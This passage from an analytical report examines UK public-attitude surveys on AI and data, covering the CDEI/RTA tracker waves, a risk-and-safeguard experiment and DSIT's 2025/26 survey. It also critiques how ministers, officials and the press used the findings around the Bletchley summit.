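| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | A human is always responsible | 50.8 | 56.8 | +6.0 |
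| Decisions are difficult to challenge | People can appeal | 52.3 | 51.4 | −0.9 |
| Decisions are difficult to understand | Reasons can be explained | 56.0 | 47.9 | −8.1 |
| People won't know AI is in use | Its use is made clear | 59.8 | 53.0 | −6.8 |
| Average | | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 |

The risk of unexplained decisions scored lower when it came with a promise to explain them. The averages suggest that this happened because the other risks came with safeguards too. Respondents had to choose between two scenarios each time, so the scores for the six risks always average about 50, and one score can rise only if others fall. When the risks appeared alone, unexplained decisions scored well because some of the competing scenarios carried a risk of data theft, which people liked much less. Safeguards made data theft less off-putting, so unexplained decisions lost this advantage. The score of 59.8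 for undisclosed AI is also relative, and means only that people minded it less than the other risks on the list.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether safeguards make people more willing to accept AI. If the safeguards had made everyone twice as comfortable with every scenario, both scenarios in each pair would have improved equally, people would have made the same choices, and the scores would have been the same as if the safeguards had reassured nobody. In its summary of Wave 3, the unit claimed that good safeguards can reduce the effect of risks on the public's "appetite for AI use", but Savanta did not measure appetite. It could have done so by letting people reject both scenarios, or by pairing a risk that had a safeguard with the same risk without one.

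The experiment provides evidence on which safeguards people value more. Those for data security and human responsibility gained the most, and "a human is always responsible" scored highest of the six. The gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 21.6 points to 12.1, so on average it mattered less which risk a scenario carried. Yet the share of decisions attributed to risk hardly changed. If the analysts calculated that share for each person and then averaged it, as is usual with this method, individuals still cared about this part of the scenario but agreed less about which version they preferred.

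Only 14% of people in the same survey put bias among AI's greatest risks, but in the experiment it was the second most off-putting risk when shown alone and the most off-putting when shown with a safeguard. Being less likely to discriminate unfairly was also the only benefit to score above 50. People seem to mind bias more when judging a particular use of AI than when ranking its dangers in general, so a list of greatest risks can understate an everyday concern.

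### Support for legislation in 2025/26

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked more directly about regulating AI in its Public Engagement Survey 2025/26 and published the results in July 2026. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 30,698 people aged 16 or over completed the survey online or on paper, about 21% of the adults at the randomly selected addresses.

People could select any number of concerns about AI. The most common was inaccurate information (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%), misleading images or videos (62%) and damage to creative or critical thinking (57%). Only 3% had no concerns. Job loss was the top risk in the tracker's Wave 3, but inaccurate information was not among the risks reported for that wave. How people rank their concerns depends partly on the options they are given.

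DSIT's questionnaire also listed "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled" among its 13 concerns, but the written results do not give the percentage of respondents who selected it. If the six concerns above were the most common, as the department's wording implies, the figure was at most 57%, which would still allow for a very widespread worry. Respondents could select job losses without giving up another choice, so this format is better for comparing everyday and catastrophic fears than the tracker's, which allowed only three choices.

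The survey then asked whether government legislation for AI was needed for four purposes.

| Purpose of legislation | Strongly agree | Tend to agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59% | 21% | 80% |
| Improve transparency about AI system development | 55% | 23% | 78% |
| Prevent AI replacing jobs | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49% | 22% | 71% |

Support was broad, and safety came first. But DSIT did not define "safer" or give examples, so people could have agreed whether they wanted to stop chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, prevent crashes by self-driving cars, or prevent human extinction. Many of the 80% probably had everyday harms in mind, since people's leading concerns were accuracy and privacy.

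The questions also made agreement easy. All four statements favoured legislation, none mentioned a drawback such as slower innovation or higher prices, and respondents had selected their concerns about AI just two questions earlier. The 80% shows that few people opposed safety laws in principle, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for such laws.

These results don't extend the tracker's trends. The tracker's published findings include no comparable question on legislation, and DSIT left regulators off its list of organisations that people might trust with data. Where the two surveys overlap, the method seems to affect the results a great deal. In the new survey, 64% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, compared with 44% in Wave 4. Agreement moved by only about four points over the tracker's four waves, so a rise of 20 points in under two years is more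 likely to come from the change of survey than from a change in public opinion.

The surveys' scores for AI's effect on society are also not directly comparable, even though 58% of respondents gave a score of 4 to 7 in both the new survey and Waves 2 and 3 of the tracker. Respondents to the new survey rated the effect AI is having now on a scale of 1 to 10, whereas tracker respondents rated the effect they expected on a scale of 0 to 10.

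## How ministers, officials and commentators used the findings around the Bletchley summit

The tracker had little visible role in the UK government's main policy papers on AI around the Bletchley summit, partly because of timing. Ministers and officials often mentioned public attitudes, but usually to argue that people must trust AI before they will use it. They seldom used the survey as evidence of which risks worried people most.

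| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2022 | CDEI publishes Wave 2 |
| 29 March 2023 | Government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 11 August to 7 September 2023 | Savanta carries out the Wave 3 interviews |
| 27 October 2023 | CDEI publishes a separate international survey on AI safety |
| 1 and 2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| 6 December 2023 | CDEI publishes Wave 3 |
| February 2024 | Government responds to the white paper consultation |
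| 16 December 2024 | RTA publishes Wave 4 |

People preparing for the summit could consult only Waves 1 and 2, which had no list of AI risks. Officials may have seen early Wave 3 figures, but nobody outside government could check or debate them.

CDEI published the Wave 3 results 105 days after the online interviews ended, compared with 107 days for Wave 2, so there is no sign in the dates that it held them back. But CDEI also commissioned a quicker survey, so a faster turnaround was possible.

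### The survey made for the summit

For CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed adults online in nine countries, including 1,090 in the UK, between 9 and 13 October 2023. CDEI published the results two weeks later. In the UK, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, and 62% supported a government-backed AI safety institute to evaluate it. Ministers were adopting the second proposal, and the government had set up such an institute by the end of the year.

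This survey covered catastrophic risks much more directly than the tracker did. Deltapoll asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. CDEI's summary gives no separate UK figure. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-designed biological weapons and humans losing control of AI.

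These answers show that many people took catastrophic risks seriously when asked about them. The summary gives no figures for worries about jobs or bias, so readers can't tell whether people put catastrophic risks ahead of everyday ones. The statement on extinction was also easy to agree with, because people did not have to give anything up for this priority and could support it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

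The tracker's results also don't show how many people were worried about loss of control over AI. In Wave 3, 34% chose it as one of AI's greatest risks, but respondents could choose only three, so someone worried about it could easily have left it out.

### What the policy papers cited

CDEI announced the first tracker results in *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022) and hoped they would inform policy and regulation. The government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), was an early opportunity to use them. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote that some people feared AI would replace or displace jobs. She gave no figure, although people surveyed in Wave 2 had been evenly split on whether AI would harm or benefit job opportunities.

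The government cited a different CDEI study, *Public expectations for AI governance*, in four notes as evidence of public expectations. CDEI had carried out that research specifically to inform the white paper. The choice was reasonable, since the study covered transparency, fairness and accountability, all among the white paper's five principles for regulators, while the tracker was still mostly about data.

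One of those notes says that the public had limited awareness of AI and knew mainly about low-risk uses. This and the Wave 2 finding that 89% had heard of AI could both be right, because it is much easier to recognise the term than to know where organisations use the technology.

In October 2023, the government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. In it, the government argued that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, and of AI's trustworthiness, which would permanently deny people the technology's benefits. This is partly a claim about public attitudes, but the government cited no survey to support it there. Elsewhere in the paper, it cited a finding by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 30% of UK adults who go online either don't consider whether information is truthful or are unsure. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science said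 that the relationship between public trust and the deployment of AI deserved more consideration than the office had given it.

The government also described its preparations for the summit as an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* lists as partners two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum and the trade association techUK. The government also held roundtables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Such events can show what experts and businesses think, but not how many members of the public agree.

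Much of Wave 3 would have fitted the summit's agenda poorly even if it had come out earlier. In its statement as chair, the UK government (2023) said the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The summit also covered specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, but not low-risk ones. Many of the tracker's questions were about particular uses of AI, such as marking homework, which probably fell outside that scope. Wave 3's list of AI's greatest risks would have been most relevant.

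The government cited the tracker in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It said it did regular research with the public to keep its approach to AI aligned with "our wider values", and cited Wave 3 in a note without giving a result. Another note refers readers to Wave 3 for an overview of the department's latest research on public attitudes.

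The response's discussion of jobs left out Wave 3's most relevant finding, that 45% of adults put job losses among AI's greatest risks. The government's survey had reported this two months earlier. The response said that "some sectors" were concerned about AI displacing jobs, and cited Institute for the Future of Work research on firms that had adopted AI and robotics, which found a positive net effect on skills and job creation. That research is better evidence of AI's effect on employment than the tracker, but the government could have used the tracker to show who was worried about job losses.

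In her foreword to the response, Donelan said the UK government's "thought leadership exercises" had revealed the main concerns about AI, which she grouped into societal harms, misuse and autonomy risks. The October discussion paper had used almost the same groups, with "loss of control" in place of autonomy risks. Both papers treat cyberattacks as misuse, so even by the government's own classification, the Wave 3 report was wrong to group cybercrime with loss of control as an "existential" risk.

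### How officials presented Wave 3

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, wrote the foreword to the Wave 3 report. He emphasised AI's benefits, the need for "justified trust" and the danger of worsening inequalities. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, he said the findings would continue to underpin the government's approach to AI and data. But he quoted none of them and did not mention the summit.

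Sylvie Hobden and Dea Begaj of CDEI gave more detail in a blog post on the day of publication. Their percentages match the report, including the 95% who had heard of AI and the 29% who wanted governments to manage it carefully in healthcare, but several of their general statements are less accurate.

| Statement in the blog post | Wave 3 results and methods |
|---|---|
| The public has "high hopes" that AI will improve education, healthcare and policing | 39% expected a positive effect on education, 51% on healthcare, and 44% on crime prevention and detection |
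| There is "heightened" concern about insecure data | 57% chose it, but the question had changed since Wave 2 |
| The method stayed consistent across all three waves | Savanta had changed some questions, the telephone screening and the weighting |

The most important problem with Hobden and Begaj's post is its omissions. They named job losses, the erosion of human skills and unfairness as the main concerns about AI but left out loss of control, although about as many people chose it as chose loss of skills, and far more chose it than chose bias. They also omitted one of the report's headline findings, that the public was becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Someone who read only the post would have thought that people's fears were entirely about everyday life and that the public was more hopeful than it was.

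Hobden and Begaj reported that people's comfort with AI depends on how it is used, and described the government's approach to regulation as "proportionate and context-based". The finding gives some support to that approach for uses such as cancer detection, but offers little guidance on the general-purpose systems at the centre of the summit. In its February response, the government said a context-based approach might not adequately address the risks from those systems, because it does not fairly allocate accountability to their developers.

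### Whether publicity explains the fear of catastrophe

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit acknowledged the fear of losing control in the report, but said it probably reflected publicity in the months before the interviews. Analysts could not test this explanation with the survey data. They had no earlier figure for comparison, and they knew whether people had recently seen a news story about data but not whether they had seen one about AI. A question on AI news would have let them check whether people who remembered such stories were more likely to choose loss of control, but not whether the stories caused the worry or worried people paid more attention to the stories.

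CDEI had better evidence on news about data, though it had nothing similar for AI. The share of people who recalled a data story rose from 40% in Wave 2 to 48% in Wave 3. Among those who could remember the story, the share who said it portrayed data use negatively rose from 53% to 65%. People remembered more bad news, but this doesn't prove that the news made them more anxious.

In its summary, CDEI attributed the fear of existential risks, but not the fear of job losses, to publicity, although the news could have influenced both. This makes the fear of existential risks look more temporary than the survey can show. Worry about a risk may be justified and lasting even if people learned of the risk from the news, which is also how most people hear about data breaches.

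### How ministers presented Wave 4

Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, introduced Wave 4 under a new government in December 2024. She linked the findings to economic growth and better public services. She said that the benefits of data and AI depended on public trust, and mentioned the public's "valid concerns" but did not specify them. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, she expected the results to help new projects such as the National Data Library match public values.

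This was much the same argument as in earlier waves. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's Wave 2 report had described low trust as a barrier to data-driven innovation. The argument gives ministers a reason to respond to public worries, but no clear basis for choosing which to address first. If the aim is to get more people to use AI, a fear that discourages use will seem more urgent than one that doesn't, however serious the danger.

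### Readings outside government

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, was already using the tracker in 2022. Its paper *Who cares what the public think?* cited Wave 1 as evidence that few people were confident in existing protections. It reported that 26% knew at least a fair amount about digital regulation, and that 31% thought the digital sector was regulated enough to protect their interests while 30% disagreed. Confidence was limited, but nearly 40% took neither side, so there was no majority for the opposite view either. The question was also about the digital sector in general, so the answers don't show whether people wanted stricter rules for AI.

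In autumn 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *What do the public think about AI?*, a review of public attitudes that addressed the summit directly. The institute pointed out that the government had invited other governments, leading AI companies and research experts, and said that policymakers still frequently overlooked the public. This objection doesn't depend on which risk people fear most, since someone who ranks extinction first could equally want the public to have a say in how governments respond.

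Others objected to the summit's choice of risks. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported in the week of the summit that the Trades Union Congress had warned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, not to lose sight of the "here and now" threats to people's jobs. The government could reply that its discussion paper covered labour market disruption and bias as well as loss of control. If Wave 3 had been available, critics could have cited its findings on the fear of job losses, and defenders of the summit's focus could have cited those on the fear of losing control.

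Savanta also conducted a poll for the summit, which PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* covered, but it was not part of the tracker.

When Wave 3 came out in December, the trade press relied heavily on CDEI's own account. UKAuthority's *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI* quoted Hobden and Begaj at length on the government's approach to regulation. Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI* repeated CDEI's claim that good safeguards can reduce the effect of risks on the public's appetite for AI, although the experiment behind that claim had not measured appetite. The article used almost the same wording as CDEI, including the word "encouragingly".

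Coverage of Wave 4 was gloomier. The journalist Sam Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, quoted the RTA as finding that concerns dominated public perceptions "despite universal awareness" of AI. The RTA had written "near universal", which is more accurate because 4% of the online sample had not heard of AI. The word "dominated" was the RTA's, and it fits the single words people typed to describe AI but not their views on AI's overall effect on society, which were 43% positive and 33% negative. Trendall's subheading, which said opinion was split, was a better summary.

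In its 2025 paper *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, the American think tank Brookings noted the lack of long-term data on public opinion about AI. It called on governments and research institutions to invest in high-quality, standardised tracking. The UK government had begun such a survey more than three years earlier, but changes to the questions had already broken several of its time series.
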